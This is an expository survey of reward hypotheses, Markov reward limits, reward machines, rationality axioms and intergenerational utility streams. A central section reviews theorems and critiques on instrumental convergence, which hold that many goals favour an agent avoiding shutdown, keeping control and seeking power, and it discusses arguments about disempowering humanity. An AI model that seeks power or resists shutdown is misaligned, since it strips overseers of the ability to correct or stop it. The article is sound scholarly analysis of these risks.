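| VNM and additivity | r(t) + u(τ) | 3, 2, 1, 0 | Its past, even when weighing one possible run against another |
| VNM and path-obliviousness | φ(end) − φ(start) | 3, 2, 3, 2 | The route, even when planning it |

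### When can summed rewards express a goal?

These theorems bear on the *reward hypothesis* of Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning. According to the hypothesis, we can think of all goals and purposes as maximizing the expected sum of a numerical reward. Whether it is true depends on what counts as a goal and as a sum.

If a goal is just one policy that fixes an action for each state, the hypothesis is trivially true, because we can reward the actions that follow the policy, much as in Shah's construction. But such a reward does little to distinguish bad failures from milder ones. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024), Skalse and Abate argue that this matters in practice because, in robotics for instance, we usually can't find the best policy. A useful reward function must therefore also rank imperfect policies correctly.

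If a goal is a full ranking of lotteries over histories, the theorems give an exact answer for plain sums: the ranking must satisfy the VNM axioms and additivity. Most work in reinforcement learning also uses a fixed discount factor, which Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, shows to be too restrictive. Pitis imagines an agent that walks along a cliff forever on a high, middle or low path. It can jump down one level at a time but can't climb back up. The options have these utilities:

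- Staying forever on the high path is worth 50, on the middle path 0, and on the low path 100.
- From the high path, jumping down twice at once is worth 70, and waiting one step first is worth 60.
- From the middle path, jumping down at once is worth 80, and waiting one step first is worth 70.

Suppose the discount factor is 0.9. The reward r for one step on the high path must satisfy 60 = r + 0.9 × 70, so r is −3, and staying there forever totals −3/(1 − 0.9) = −30. On the middle path, 70 = r + 0.9 × 80, so r is −2, and staying there forever totals −20. The high path should be 50 better than the middle one, but it comes out 10 worse. Every other fixed factor gives the same gap of 10, so none of them works. Suitable rewards can reproduce all the utilities if the factor depends on the step, with 0.5 for staying on the high path, 0.875 for staying on the middle path and 0.9 for everything else.

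Pitis derives such variable discount factors from seven axioms about pairs of a state and a policy. The factor may exceed 1 at some steps, as long as the agent discounts in the long run. An MDP with a fixed discount factor can still reproduce the best policy and its utility, but it may rank the other policies wrongly, as in the cliff example.

Bowling and colleagues reach a similar result for histories of observations and actions. They add one axiom to the VNM axioms, *temporal γ-indifference*. Each step t has a factor γ(t) between 0 and 1, and for any lotteries A and B, the agent must be indifferent between these two mixtures:

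- t·A with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), and otherwise B
- t·B with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), and otherwise A

Putting a step t in front of two futures A and B multiplies the difference between their utilities by γ(t), so u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t)(u(A) − u(B)). The five axioms hold if and only if u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h) for every step t and history h. The new axiom amounts to memorylessness if γ(t) can be any positive number, and to additivity if γ(t) is fixed at 1.

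The robot with the values 3, 2, 0 and −0.5 therefore fits the reward hypothesis if and only if a sum may include a discount that varies by step. Its multiplier of 1/2 for the office can be interpreted as the probability that a run continues. A robot with a plain sum of rewards would rank the histories in the same way if a guard ended half of all runs that went through the office, before the parcel was delivered. Pitis's factors above 1 can't be interpreted this way, because a probability can't exceed 1.

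### What Markov rewards cannot express

A *Markov reward* depends only on the latest step. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) consider three ways to specify a task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of histories of a fixed length. They prove that, for each way, some tasks have no suitable Markov reward. One of their examples has two states and two actions, and the acceptable policies are those that take a different action in each state.

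A robot that passes two plants and should water exactly one of them has the same task. Let the reward be a for watering the first plant and b for skipping it, and c for watering the second and d for skipping it. The acceptable policies get a + d and b + c, while watering both gets a + c and watering neither gets b + d. Each pair adds up to a + b + c + d, so the two acceptable policies can't both beat the two unacceptable ones. Discounting doesn't change this, because it only rescales c and d. Bowling and colleagues point out that such preferences violate their new axiom. Skipping the second plant is better if the robot watered the first, and watering it is better otherwise, just as the inspection rule reverses the ranking of the two endings.

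Abel and colleagues give a second example, in which an agent on a grid may pick any direction but must always move in that direction. If a state records only the agent's position, no Markov reward makes the four acceptable policies better than all others.

Such tasks aren't rare. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and in nearly every setting some of the sets had no suitable reward. The share with a suitable reward fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. Abel and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward for a given task and environment, or determines that none exists. But a task may have a suitable reward in each of several environments and still have no single reward that works in all of them.

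Skalse and Abate find similar limits for whole classes of goals. When an agent has several reward functions, a single Markov reward can replace them only if the goal amounts to maximizing a weighted sum. This usually rules out maximizing the smaller of two expected totals, since the best next action may depend on which total is lower so far. Markov rewards also can't capture risk-averse attitudes to the total reward, or most *modal* goals, which concern what the agent could do, such as "you should always be able to return to the start". *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) argues that goals with different discount rates may not combine into a single Markov reward, even if each goal has one.

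Some goals violate the VNM axioms themselves. Bowling and colleagues describe an agent that maximizes one expected reward while keeping a second from falling below zero on average. Suppose option A gives expected rewards of 0.5 and 0, option B gives 1 and −1, and option C gives 0 and 1. The agent prefers A to B, because B breaks the limit. Mixed with C in equal parts, A gives 0.25 and 0.5, and B gives 0.5 and 0. Both mixtures meet the limit, so the agent now prefers the one with B. This reversal violates independence, so no single reward can express the agent's goal. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) applies the point to animals, which must keep several needs satisfied at once. Weights that change with the situation, such as a stronger concern for water when an animal is thirsty, don't by themselves refute the reward hypothesis, because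 the situation can become part of the state.

### Adding memory to the state

When preferences depend on the past, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh suggest including more of the past in the state. A common way to do this is with a *reward machine*, which Rodrigo Toro Icarte and colleagues introduced in 2018. It is a small automaton that runs alongside the environment, changes state when certain events occur, and assigns rewards that depend on its state and the latest events. *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (2026) explains that the reward is then Markov for the pair of environment state and machine state, even though the machine state depends on the past.

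For the inspection rule, a marker that records whether the robot has entered the office is enough. The machine gives 3 for a handover and 2 for the floor while the marker is off, and 0 for a handover and 1 for the floor while it is on. The marker splits the lobby into two states, and an ordinary Markov reward can specify the better action in each.

Pairing environment states with machine states makes the state space larger. Six environment states and two machine states give twelve pairs, of which nine can occur. In general, remembering k separate yes-or-no facts can require 2ᵏ machine states. If the right ending depended differently on every possible past, the machine would need one state for each history, and tracking its state would be no simpler than tracking the whole history. A learning agent also has more to learn, since experience in one lobby doesn't automatically carry over to the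 other.

Reward machines have other limits. According to *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026), they can describe the same patterns as regular expressions, the formulas programmers use to search text, so they can't check whether a robot has made as many deliveries as pickups when there is no upper limit on either. Unlike temporal logic, they also can't express goals about endless sequences, such as returning to the depot again and again forever. An ordinary reward machine outputs fixed numbers, so it can't represent noisy rewards, a gap that *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) addresses. Somebody also has to supply the rule that recognizes events such as "in the office". *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (2026) proposes machines that work without such a rule, while *RM-VLM* (2026) starts from task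 descriptions in ordinary language.

The memory can sometimes be very small. In *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025) add a single number to the state, called the *stock*, that tracks the rewards received so far. For many goals that depend on the whole distribution of total reward, some optimal policy then uses only the state and the stock. For example, an agent that wants to keep its total within a certain range needs to know the total so far but not how it came about.

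Haskell (2026), in *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes*, derives from an agent's preferences the smallest memory that lets it evaluate its plans step by step. Haskell merges two histories if they end in the same physical state, if every plan is equally good after either of them, and if they remain equivalent after any further step. The two routes to the lobby merge with the values 3, 2, 3 and 2, but stay separate under the inspection rule. They also stay separate with 3, 2, 1 and 0, because Haskell compares whole lives, and a life that includes the office is worth less. In that last case, a robot that only has to choose its next action could still forget the route. The memory an objective requires therefore depends on whether the agent must evaluate its whole history or only decide what to do next.

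### Are the axioms demands of rationality?

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh defend memorylessness by analogy with prediction. The present state of a Markov process contains everything relevant to predicting the future, so it seems reasonable that it should also contain everything relevant to comparing futures. The analogy is weak, because a promise I made to deliver a parcel may make no difference to what can happen next and still give me a reason to deliver it.

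An agent can violate memorylessness and still be consistent over time. The robot with the inspection rule can plan at the depot what to do after each route, and in the lobby it still agrees with that plan. Pitis includes *dynamic consistency*, the requirement that an agent's later preferences agree with its earlier plans, among the seven axioms of rationality. Pitis treats independence from the past as an assumption instead, and justifies it partly as a constraint on how designers build agents. Haskell also requires dynamic consistency of agents whose preferences depend on their full history.

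Memorylessness is therefore better understood as a modeling convenience. It suits an agent that can't remember its past, and it resembles the stationarity condition that the economist Tjalling Koopmans proposed for endless streams of consumption. It restricts preferences only if we fix the description of the state in advance. Pitis shows how to restore memorylessness for any preferences over histories by building an internal state, which groups histories that end in the same state and are equivalent under the agent's preferences.

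Additivity is even less plausible as a requirement of rationality, because it excludes ordinary caution. Megiddo (2023), in *Remarks on Utility in Repeated Bets*, argues that adding up the utilities of successive bets is inconsistent with the VNM theory when the prizes are money. Suppose an agent values each dollar less than the one before. Two prizes of $5 then have a higher summed utility than one prize of $10, although the agent ends up with $10 either way. An agent can therefore satisfy the VNM axioms and have good reason not to be additive. This is consistent with the theorem about additivity, which doesn't imply that all VNM agents are additive.

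The main reason to assume additive rewards is that they make computation easier. They allow *dynamic programming*, which works backward from the end and solves each state once instead of once for every history. Abel and Ho suggest that researchers arguably chose their assumptions about how rewards combine for this purpose. Research on learning human preferences treats additivity as optional. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) adopts it as an axiom, while *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) allows preferences over histories that no sum of rewards can represent.

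Whether additivity holds is hard to tell from people's choices. Marklund and Van Roy point out that someone comparing two unfinished chess games may prefer the one in which the opponent has lost a queen, even if they care only about winning. Their choice reflects what they expect to happen next, and an observer who ignored this would wrongly conclude that they valued the capture itself.

Continuity, one of the VNM axioms, is also optional. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) drops it and keeps memorylessness. Each step then has a list of rewards in order of priority, and a matrix replaces the multiplier. The agent compares expected totals for the first priority and considers the second only to break a tie. Such an agent can treat one outcome as so bad that no gain justifies even a tiny added chance of it. It gives up a high reward for a slightly safer route,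 and pursues the reward when both routes are equally safe. This may be too cautious for a world where every action carries some risk, but the agent's preferences remain complete and transitive.

Path-obliviousness suits some goals, such as a swimmer's goal of winning a race. A figure skater who cares about the performance as well as the result is just as rational.

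## Which objectives make power useful to an agent?

The axioms in the last section fix the form of a utility function but not what it favors. We can ask how many utility functions of a given form favor the same action. *Instrumental convergence* is the tendency of many different goals to favor the same means, such as staying in operation and keeping options open. *Power* here means the ability to bring about many different outcomes. The AI researcher Alex Turner found a way to count the goals for which power is useful. That number depends heavily on whether the goals rank states, observations or actions.

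### Counting by relabeling

Turner takes any utility function and reassigns its values among the outcomes in every possible way. Most goals favor an action, in this sense, if most of these reassignments favor it whichever utility function we start from.

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, illustrate the method with the video game Pac-Man. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he can go on to eat either a cherry or an apple. Suppose these three outcomes have values of 10, 5 and 0 in some order:

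| Ghost | Cherry | Apple | Best move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Left |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Left |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Right |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Right |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Right |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Right |

Going right is best in four of the six cases, because two of the three outcomes lie that way.

Suppose one action leads to a single outcome, D, while another keeps N different outcomes within reach. Take any relabeling that makes D strictly the best. Swapping D's value with that of any of the N other outcomes makes the second action strictly better. These N swaps never produce the same relabeling twice, because we can undo each one by finding the new best outcome and giving its value back to D. So for every relabeling that makes the first action strictly better, at least N make the second strictly better. Keeping the N outcomes within reach is therefore optimal for at least N/(N+1) of all relabelings.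 Ties can only raise this share, since both actions are then optimal.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved results of this kind for MDPs. They also defined a measure of a state's power:

POWER(s, γ) = (1−γ)/γ × the average of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V* is the largest discounted sum of rewards that the agent can get from state s, and the average is taken over the reward functions it might have. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for the present state, which the agent can no longer affect. The factor in front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. Suppose the reward for each state is a random number between 0 and 1. A shutdown state that the agent can never leave has a POWER of 1/2, the average of one draw. If the agent can either stay where it is or move to a neighboring state and stay there, its state has a POWER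 of 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws.

Turner's dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), proves that an action can tend to lead to more POWER without tending to be optimal, because gaining power can be a detour.

The basic effect appears in chess programs. Beal and Smith gave a program random values for the positions it considered, and found that versions that searched further ahead beat those that searched less far. The highest random value is more likely to lie along a branch with many positions than along one with few. The program that searched further therefore tended to choose moves that kept its pieces mobile, which is also a good strategy in chess.

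### Four pixels and ten steps

To compare objectives, Turner uses the example of an agent that controls a black-and-white screen. In a small version, the screen has four pixels, all white at first, and the agent flips one at each of ten steps. If it flips pixel 1 first, it loses control and the image then freezes for the other nine steps. If it flips pixel 2 first, it keeps control for those nine steps.

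Suppose the agent's utility depends on its observation history, here the sequence of images. Starting with pixel 1 leaves only one possible sequence. Starting with pixel 2 leaves 4⁹ = 262,144, because the agent has four choices at each of nine steps and each image shows which pixel the agent just flipped. Starting with pixel 2 is therefore better or equally good for at least 262,144 out of every 262,145 relabelings. Turner's version has 10,000 pixels and fifty steps, so the comparison is 10¹⁹⁶ sequences to 1.

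Now suppose the history also includes the agent's commands. After starting with pixel 1, the agent can still send any of four commands at each step, even though none of them changes the image. Each start now leads to 262,144 histories. We can pair each history from one start with a history from the other and swap their values. This turns every relabeling that favors pixel 1 into one that favors pixel 2, and vice versa, so equal numbers of relabelings favor each start and the tendency to keep control disappears.

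For a state-based objective, Turner treats the screen as an MDP in which the last image stays forever. An agent that maximizes its average reward per step then cares only about the last image. Turner counts 2⁴ = 16 final images that the agent can reach if it keeps control and one if it doesn't, so the agent reaches 16/17 of these images by keeping control.

This count is too high if the agent must flip exactly one pixel at every step. The number of black pixels then alternates between odd and even, so it must be even after ten steps, or after Turner's fifty. Only eight images have an even number of black pixels: one with none, six with two and one with four. The agent can reach all eight after starting with pixel 2, so the guaranteed share is 8/9. The agent could reach all sixteen images if it could also skip a step.

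| What the utility depends on | Outcomes without control | Outcomes with control | Relabelings for which keeping control is optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final image | 1 | 8 | At least 8/9 |
| All images | 1 | 262,144 | At least 262,144/262,145 |
| All images and commands | 262,144 | 262,144 | Half, apart from ties |

Turner therefore describes instrumental convergence as moderate for state-based rewards, strong for observation histories and nonexistent for action-observation histories. The gap between the first two widens with longer runs. With twenty steps instead of ten, an agent that keeps control could produce about 275 billion sequences of images, but still only eight final images.

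### Why a history-based objective is not automatically safe

The last two rows of the table are both history-based objectives, but they differ in how useful they make power. An agent that cares about everything it observes benefits from control at every step, while an agent that cares only about the final image needs just enough control to produce it. The author in Ngo's example, who wants a book read every year for a thousand years, has to guard against trouble the whole time. Turner suggests that an agent with a random utility function over observation histories might be far more dangerous than one with a random reward function over states.

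Including actions removes the tendency only for objectives with no further structure. Suppose we give each of the 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 histories of images and commands a random value between 0 and 1. Every history is then equally likely to be the best, so the agent's commands look like ten rolls of a four-sided die, similar to the random twitching of Shah's robot. In a quarter of cases, the agent gives up control at the first step.

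Turner and Tadepalli describe a similar contrast in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. Suppose the agent has five possible first actions and will die unless it climbs down a ladder. If its reward depends on the first action, at least four-fifths of the relabelings make some other action optimal, and the agent dies. If its reward depends on where it ends up, most relabelings favor the ladder.

An agent that acts at random isn't much use, so designers would choose a more structured objective, which can bring back the tendency to keep control. For example, an objective over images is also an objective over images and commands that ignores the commands, and it favors keeping control as strongly as before. Such objectives are a tiny fraction of all possible objectives over actions and observations, but people who want results from a machine are likely to choose one. Turner and Tadepalli likewise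 consider an agent less worrying, but also less useful, if we can direct it only toward particular actions rather than toward outcomes.

The even split also depends on what we record, and it assumes that an agent without control keeps sending commands. If the agent stops sending commands when it loses control, only one history follows from starting with pixel 1, and the tendency is as strong as it was for images alone.

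A final-state objective also loses the tendency if the final state records every command, as a complete logbook would, because each sequence of commands then ends in a different state. Turner points out that this happens whenever the agent observes the full state and the dynamics are reversible in time. Counting final states is then the same as counting sequences of commands, and neither start has an advantage.

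### From coherence to power

Coherence alone rules out no behavior when outcomes are whole histories, but Turner argues that it can still be evidence about what an agent will do. Every coherent ranking of lotteries has a matching utility function, so relabeling the outcomes in one relabels them in the other. If 8/9 of the relabeled utility functions favor keeping control, then 8/9 of the relabeled rankings do too.

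Suppose we know nothing about the agent at the screen and think it equally likely to start with any of the four pixels. The chance that it gives up control is then 1/4. Now we learn that it has coherent preferences over sequences of images, with no ties, and always acts on them. Three of the four starts keep control, and together they allow 3 × 262,144 = 786,432 sequences. The fourth gives up control and allows only one. If all relabelings are equally likely, the chance that the agent gives up control falls to 1 in 786,433. If we learn instead that its coherent preferences are over images and commands, the chance stays at 1/4.

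This argument is compatible with those of Shah and Ngo because it assumes, in addition to coherence, that the outcomes leave out the agent's own actions and that we have no reason to expect some relabelings more than others. Its conclusion is also only probabilistic, since a coherent agent may still like the frozen screen best.

### When one position gives more power than another

On Turner's screen, each sequence of commands always has the same result. When results are uncertain, counting outcomes may not be enough. For example, relabeling outcomes can't turn a fair coin toss between two outcomes into an even lottery over three. Christian Tarsney studies such cases in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, using an agent that maximizes expected utility and has a randomly drawn utility function. The draw favors no outcome over another and rules out no utility function in advance,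 except those that assign every outcome the same utility.

Suppose one position offers every lottery that a second position offers, and some others. Tarsney proves that this random agent is more likely to choose the first position than the second. The agent is certain to choose the first if, for every lottery available in the second, the first offers that lottery and also lets the agent shift a little probability from any outcome to any other. Extra money or computing power might make such shifts possible.

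Survival usually meets at least the weaker condition. Destroying an agent results in one lottery, and a surviving agent could get roughly the same lottery by doing nothing. This assumes that the agent doesn't care about its own conduct. An agent that does may treat staying idle and being destroyed as different histories, even if the rest of the world turns out the same.

The philosopher Dmitri Gallow objects that some definitions of power make its usefulness trivial. If power is the ability to pursue your ends effectively and without giving anything up, more of it must be useful. Tarsney replies that the results also apply when gaining power has a downside. An agent that can gain power in the stronger sense will accept a risk of a bad outcome to get it, if the risk is small enough.

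Tarsney also proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict which one a random agent is more likely to choose. Suppose there are three outcomes. In the first position, the agent can rule out any one of them and face even odds between the other two. In the second, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 3/5, which leaves 1/5 for each of the others. An agent that is easy to please gives two outcomes a utility of 1 and the third a utility of 0. Its expected utility is 1 in the first position and 4/5 in the second. An agent that is hard to please gives only one outcome a utility of 1, so its expected utility is 1/2 in the first position and 3/5 in the second. We can't say which position a random agent will probably choose unless we know how common each kind of agent is.

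The prediction is firmer for an agent with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Most goals give an agent reason to seek such power unless pursuing it has very serious drawbacks or the alternative is already very good. Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence may be relatively uninformative in a world where many agents compete, none can get close to absolute power, and seeking it is risky.

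Tarsney briefly considers agents with preferences about their own actions. An agent with a strong enough aversion to seeking power won't seek it, so we can't be certain what an agent will choose. But if we know nothing about the agent, an attraction to seeking power seems as likely as an aversion, and Tarsney suggests that such agents may still be more likely than not to choose power. Turner's result for action histories doesn't contradict this, because Tarsney adds preferences about actions to existing preferences about outcomes, while Turner's relabelings treat every history as a separate item, so outcomes have no weight of their own.

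### Do the counts apply to trained systems?

Turner has become one of the critics of this work. In May 2023, Turner added a note to *The More Power At Stake, The Stronger Instrumental Convergence Gets*, an earlier post that presents the N/(N+1) rule. In the note, Turner stands by the post's narrow technical claims but calls the post "practically irrelevant to alignment", the problem of getting AI systems to have the goals people intend. Turner's reason is that a reward function is not a goal. Training usually uses reward as a signal for adjusting a neural network, and the resulting network may not have reward as its goal or act optimally.

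Turner and Tadepalli had already dropped the assumption that the agent acts optimally. Their argument requires only that the agent's decisions are *retargetable*, meaning that for every setting of the agent's parameters that favors the smaller set of outcomes, there are several relabeled settings that favor the larger one. Agents that maximize expected utility are retargetable, and so are agents that pick an outcome at random, but an agent that always heads for the ghost is not.

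The same idea applies to training methods. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, an older learning algorithm, DQN, never leaves the first room, so no reward can train it to go anywhere else. A later algorithm, Go-Explore, discovers far more of the game, so different rewards can direct it to different places. Turner and Tadepalli expect better training methods to be more retargetable, since developers want methods that can teach many tasks. They then suggest that different rewards would give a capable system different internal goals, but they call this speculation.

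Another objection is that an outcome can make up a large share of the possibilities and still be unlikely. A neural network can learn to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples, even though almost every function that fits those examples gives wrong answers to most other sums. Training strongly favors some functions over others, and it may favor some goals over others too. Turner, who wrote two papers on counting arguments, has joked that those arguments are irrelevant.

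We could weight the possibilities by assuming that simpler utility functions are more likely. Rohin Shah at first thought that the tendency would still hold under this assumption, because a relabeled function is only slightly more complex than the original. A reader replied that describing the right relabeling may take a lot of information, and Shah withdrew the argument.

In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad questions whether the theorems support the conclusion people draw from them. Power can be useful for many goals without many agents pursuing it. Arguments for catastrophe also require that many agents would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but Thorstad wouldn't rob a bank even if there were no risk of getting caught, because other people's welfare and the rule of law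 matter too. Turner and colleagues prove that keeping options open is optimal for most relabelings, but they only conjecture that patient agents will accumulate resources at the expense of others. Thorstad also cites Gallow's point that disempowering people may close off options, since it leaves fewer agents to interact with.

Tarsney agrees that power need not come at anyone's expense. If each person in a group would accept any pizza topping another suggested, everyone would have absolute power over the pizza. But when people want different things and won't defer to each other, one person can be sure of getting their way only if the others can't prevent it. The theorems therefore need a further premise about conflict to imply anything about disempowerment.

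Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, adds an objection to counting states. Suppose designers replace the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can move around in but never leave. Each state stands for a harmless activity, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem of Turner and colleagues implies that entering it tends to be optimal. If agents would therefore enter it, designers have an easy way to make them harmless. If a sophisticated agent would instead see Dreamland as little different from shutdown, the number of states is a poor guide to behavior.

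The screen example has the same weakness. Once we record commands that do nothing, the frozen screen has 262,144 possible histories, which makes it similar to Dreamland. Turner notes that the N/(N+1) rule gives the same answer if we describe all outcomes in finer detail, but agreed with a reader that the answer can change if we add detail to only one side. Broome's rule from the second section offers a reply to Thorstad. If nothing justifies preferring one number of sheep to another, or one useless command to another, each of these branches contains a single outcome, and keeping control is favored again. But this reply relies on a judgment about which differences matter, so the count no longer follows from the structure of the environment alone.

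Thorstad's last objection is that relabelings don't influence what an agent does. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping these values would favor robbery, and adding blackmail and murder to the options would create many more relabelings that favor crime, but the existence of these relabelings doesn't make Thorstad more likely to commit a crime. A relabeling matters only if the agent could easily have ended up with those values, and Thorstad thinks that even imperfect training can make catastrophic values unlikely. As evidence of moral understanding, Thorstad reports that the language model GPT-4o refused, in a hypothetical case, to give everyone tumors to cure cancer faster. This is weak evidence about how a system would act if it had the opportunity.

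Retargetability is a partial reply. If a training method can produce many different goals, some relabelings correspond to systems that developers could have built by choosing another reward. But developers don't choose rewards at random, and the theorems don't show how often their choices go wrong. Tarsney also leaves this question open, and doesn't argue that the goals of real AI systems will be close to random. Still, Tarsney thinks that if a system is powerful enough to threaten humanity, even a 50% chance that it will seek power is more than enough reason to worry.

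## Can a ranking of endless histories treat all times equally?

Economists have long studied rankings of endless histories. They usually reduce each history to a *utility stream*, a list of welfare levels (x₁, x₂, x₃, …), one for each period. A period may be a generation, or a day of a delivery robot's work, scored 1 if that day's parcels arrive and 0 if they don't.

If the robot runs for only ten days, its designers can add up the ten scores. Swapping two days' scores leaves the total unchanged, and raising any score increases it. *Existence of Richter-Peleg Representation for General Preferences* (2025) notes that the same holds for any finite number of periods, so equal treatment and sensitivity to every period don't conflict in these cases.

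If a history has no last day, its total is often infinite. The streams (1, 1, 1, …) and (0, 1, 1, …) both add up to infinity, although the first is better on day one and no worse on any other day. The mathematician Frank Ramsey met this problem in 1928. Lauwers (2014), in *The axiomatic approach to the ranking of infinite streams*, explains that without discounting, many different plans reached the same infinite total. Ramsey thought that any preference for earlier generations arises "merely from the weakness of the imagination", but he still discounted the future in some calculations.

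Equal treatment also needs a new definition. We might ask for indifference between any two streams that contain the same levels in a different order. But (1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, …) and (1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, …) each contain infinitely many ones and infinitely many zeros, so we can rearrange either into the other, even though the second is better on day two and otherwise the same. By a similar rearrangement, a stream with 99 good days in every hundred would be no better than a stream with one. Economists therefore usually work with two weaker conditions:

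- *Finite anonymity*: two streams are equally good if they differ only by swapping the levels of finitely many periods.
- *Strong Pareto*: a stream becomes better if some period gains and none loses.

*There can be equitable social welfare orders but no fair voting system* (2026) describes how much further equal treatment can go. A ranking can satisfy strong Pareto and still be indifferent to a family of rearrangements, as long as repeating any one of them enough times returns any given period to its place. Swapping every odd day with the even day after it meets this condition.

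### Koopmans's theorem

In 1960, Tjalling Koopmans set out conditions that lead to discounting. Lauwers presents a later version with five axioms for a complete and transitive ranking of streams:

- Continuity: a small change in a stream can't drastically change its place in the ranking. The distance between two streams is the largest difference in any one period.
- Sensitivity: changing the first period alone sometimes makes a stream better or worse.
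- Independence: the ranking of first-period levels doesn't depend on what follows, and neither does the ranking of levels for the first two periods together. The ranking of later periods doesn't depend on the first.
- Stationarity: adding the same first period to two streams, or removing it, leaves their order unchanged.
- Monotonicity: a stream is at least as good as another if it is at least as good in every period.

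The theorem states that any such ranking orders streams by

D(x) = (1−α)[u(x₁) + αu(x₂) + α²u(x₃) + …],

where u is a continuous function that never decreases and α is a discount factor strictly between 0 and 1. Independence lets us split the value of a stream into a part for the first period and a part for the rest. By stationarity, we can value the rest with the same function D, so D(x₁, x₂, …) = (1−α)u(x₁) + αD(x₂, x₃, …). Applying this equation again and again produces the powers of α.

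The axioms don't fix α, and small differences in it have large effects over long periods. In a calculation Lauwers cites, a dollar invested for 200 years must return more than $16.13 to be better than a dollar spent now if the discount rate is 1.4% a year, and more than $206.11 if the rate is 2.7%.

Lauwers also describes an economy that depends on a forest. If every generation cuts moderately, each has a welfare of 0.25 forever. Alternatively, n generations can hold back and live at 0.1, the next n can cut at the full rate and live at 1, and everyone after them gets 0. With u(x) = x and a discount factor of 0.99, the second plan is best at n = 79, where its value is about 0.30. A discounter therefore prefers it to moderate cutting, which has a value of 0.25. With a factor closer to 1, the forest is still destroyed, but later.

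The economist Graciela Chichilnisky calls this neglect of the distant future a *dictatorship of the present*. Whenever one stream is better than another, it stays better no matter how both change after some finite number of periods. Suppose welfare lies between 0 and 1, u(x) = x and the discount factor is 0.9. A constant 0.6 is better than a constant 0.5, and it stays better even if it drops to 0 after period 23 while the other rises to 1. Asheim, Banerjee and Mitra (2020), in *How stationarity contradicts intergenerational equity*, prove that the same holds, for streams that approach a fixed level, under any real-valued function that satisfies continuity, strong Pareto and stationarity.

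Koopmans preferred, on ethical grounds, to treat generations equally, but gave this up because it conflicted with the other axioms. In a 1975 Nobel lecture, Koopmans said it was "perhaps a pity, but not a sin" to deny distant generations a permanently higher level of consumption.

### Why no continuous ranking treats all times equally

Koopmans's theorem doesn't show which of the five axioms conflicts with treating all times equally. *The Evaluation of Infinite Utility Streams* (Diamond 1965) shows that even without independence and stationarity, no complete and transitive ranking satisfies finite anonymity, strong Pareto and continuity.

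A short argument shows why. Let the levels lie between 0 and 1, and consider the stream

x = (0; 1; 1/2, 1; 1/3, 2/3, 1; …),

which starts with 0 and continues in longer and longer blocks that climb to 1 in equal steps. Let z be the same stream with a 1 in the first period instead of a 0. By strong Pareto, z is better than x.

Now take the third block of x and move its final 1 to the first period. Shift the block's other two levels one place later, and put the 0 at the start of the block. The result is

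(1; 1; 1/2, 1; 0, 1/3, 2/3; …),

which only reorders four periods of x and is therefore equally good. It differs from z by 1/3 in each period of the third block and nowhere else. If we use the hundredth block instead, the difference is never more than 1/100. So there are streams as close to z as we like that are exactly as good as x. By continuity, z can't be better than x, which contradicts strong Pareto.

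Continuity is a natural condition to give up because it depends on how we measure distance. Lauwers points out that if we count any two different streams as far apart, every ranking is continuous. With the usual distance, a loss of 1/100 in each of a hundred periods is a small change, but an agent that cares about totals would disagree because the losses add up to 1.

### Why no real-valued function does either

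In 2003, Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra proved a stronger result that doesn't mention continuity. No function that gives each stream a real number satisfies both finite anonymity and strong Pareto, even if every period has a level of 0 or 1. We can prove it by supposing that there is such a function, W:

1. List all the fractions between 0 and 1 in some order, q₁, q₂, q₃, and so on. This is possible because the fractions are *countable*, which means that we can number them.
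2. For each real number r between 0 and 1, let x(r) be the stream that has a 1 in period n if qₙ is less than r, and a 0 otherwise.
3. Let y(r) be the same stream with its first 0 changed to a 1. By strong Pareto, W(y(r)) is greater than W(x(r)), so there is an interval between them on the number line.
4. Take any number s greater than r. Wherever x(r) has a 1, so does x(s). Infinitely many fractions lie between r and s, so x(s) also has a 1 in infinitely many other periods.
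5. The extra 1 in y(r) may fall in a period where x(s) has a 0. If so, swap it into one of the periods from step 4, which leaves the value unchanged by finite anonymity. The resulting stream is nowhere better than x(s) and is worse in infinitely many periods. W(y(r)) is therefore less than W(x(s)).
6. The whole interval for r thus lies below the interval for s, so no two of these intervals overlap. Each contains a fraction that none of the others contains.
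7. There would then be at least as many fractions as real numbers between 0 and 1. But the real numbers are uncountable, so W can't exist.

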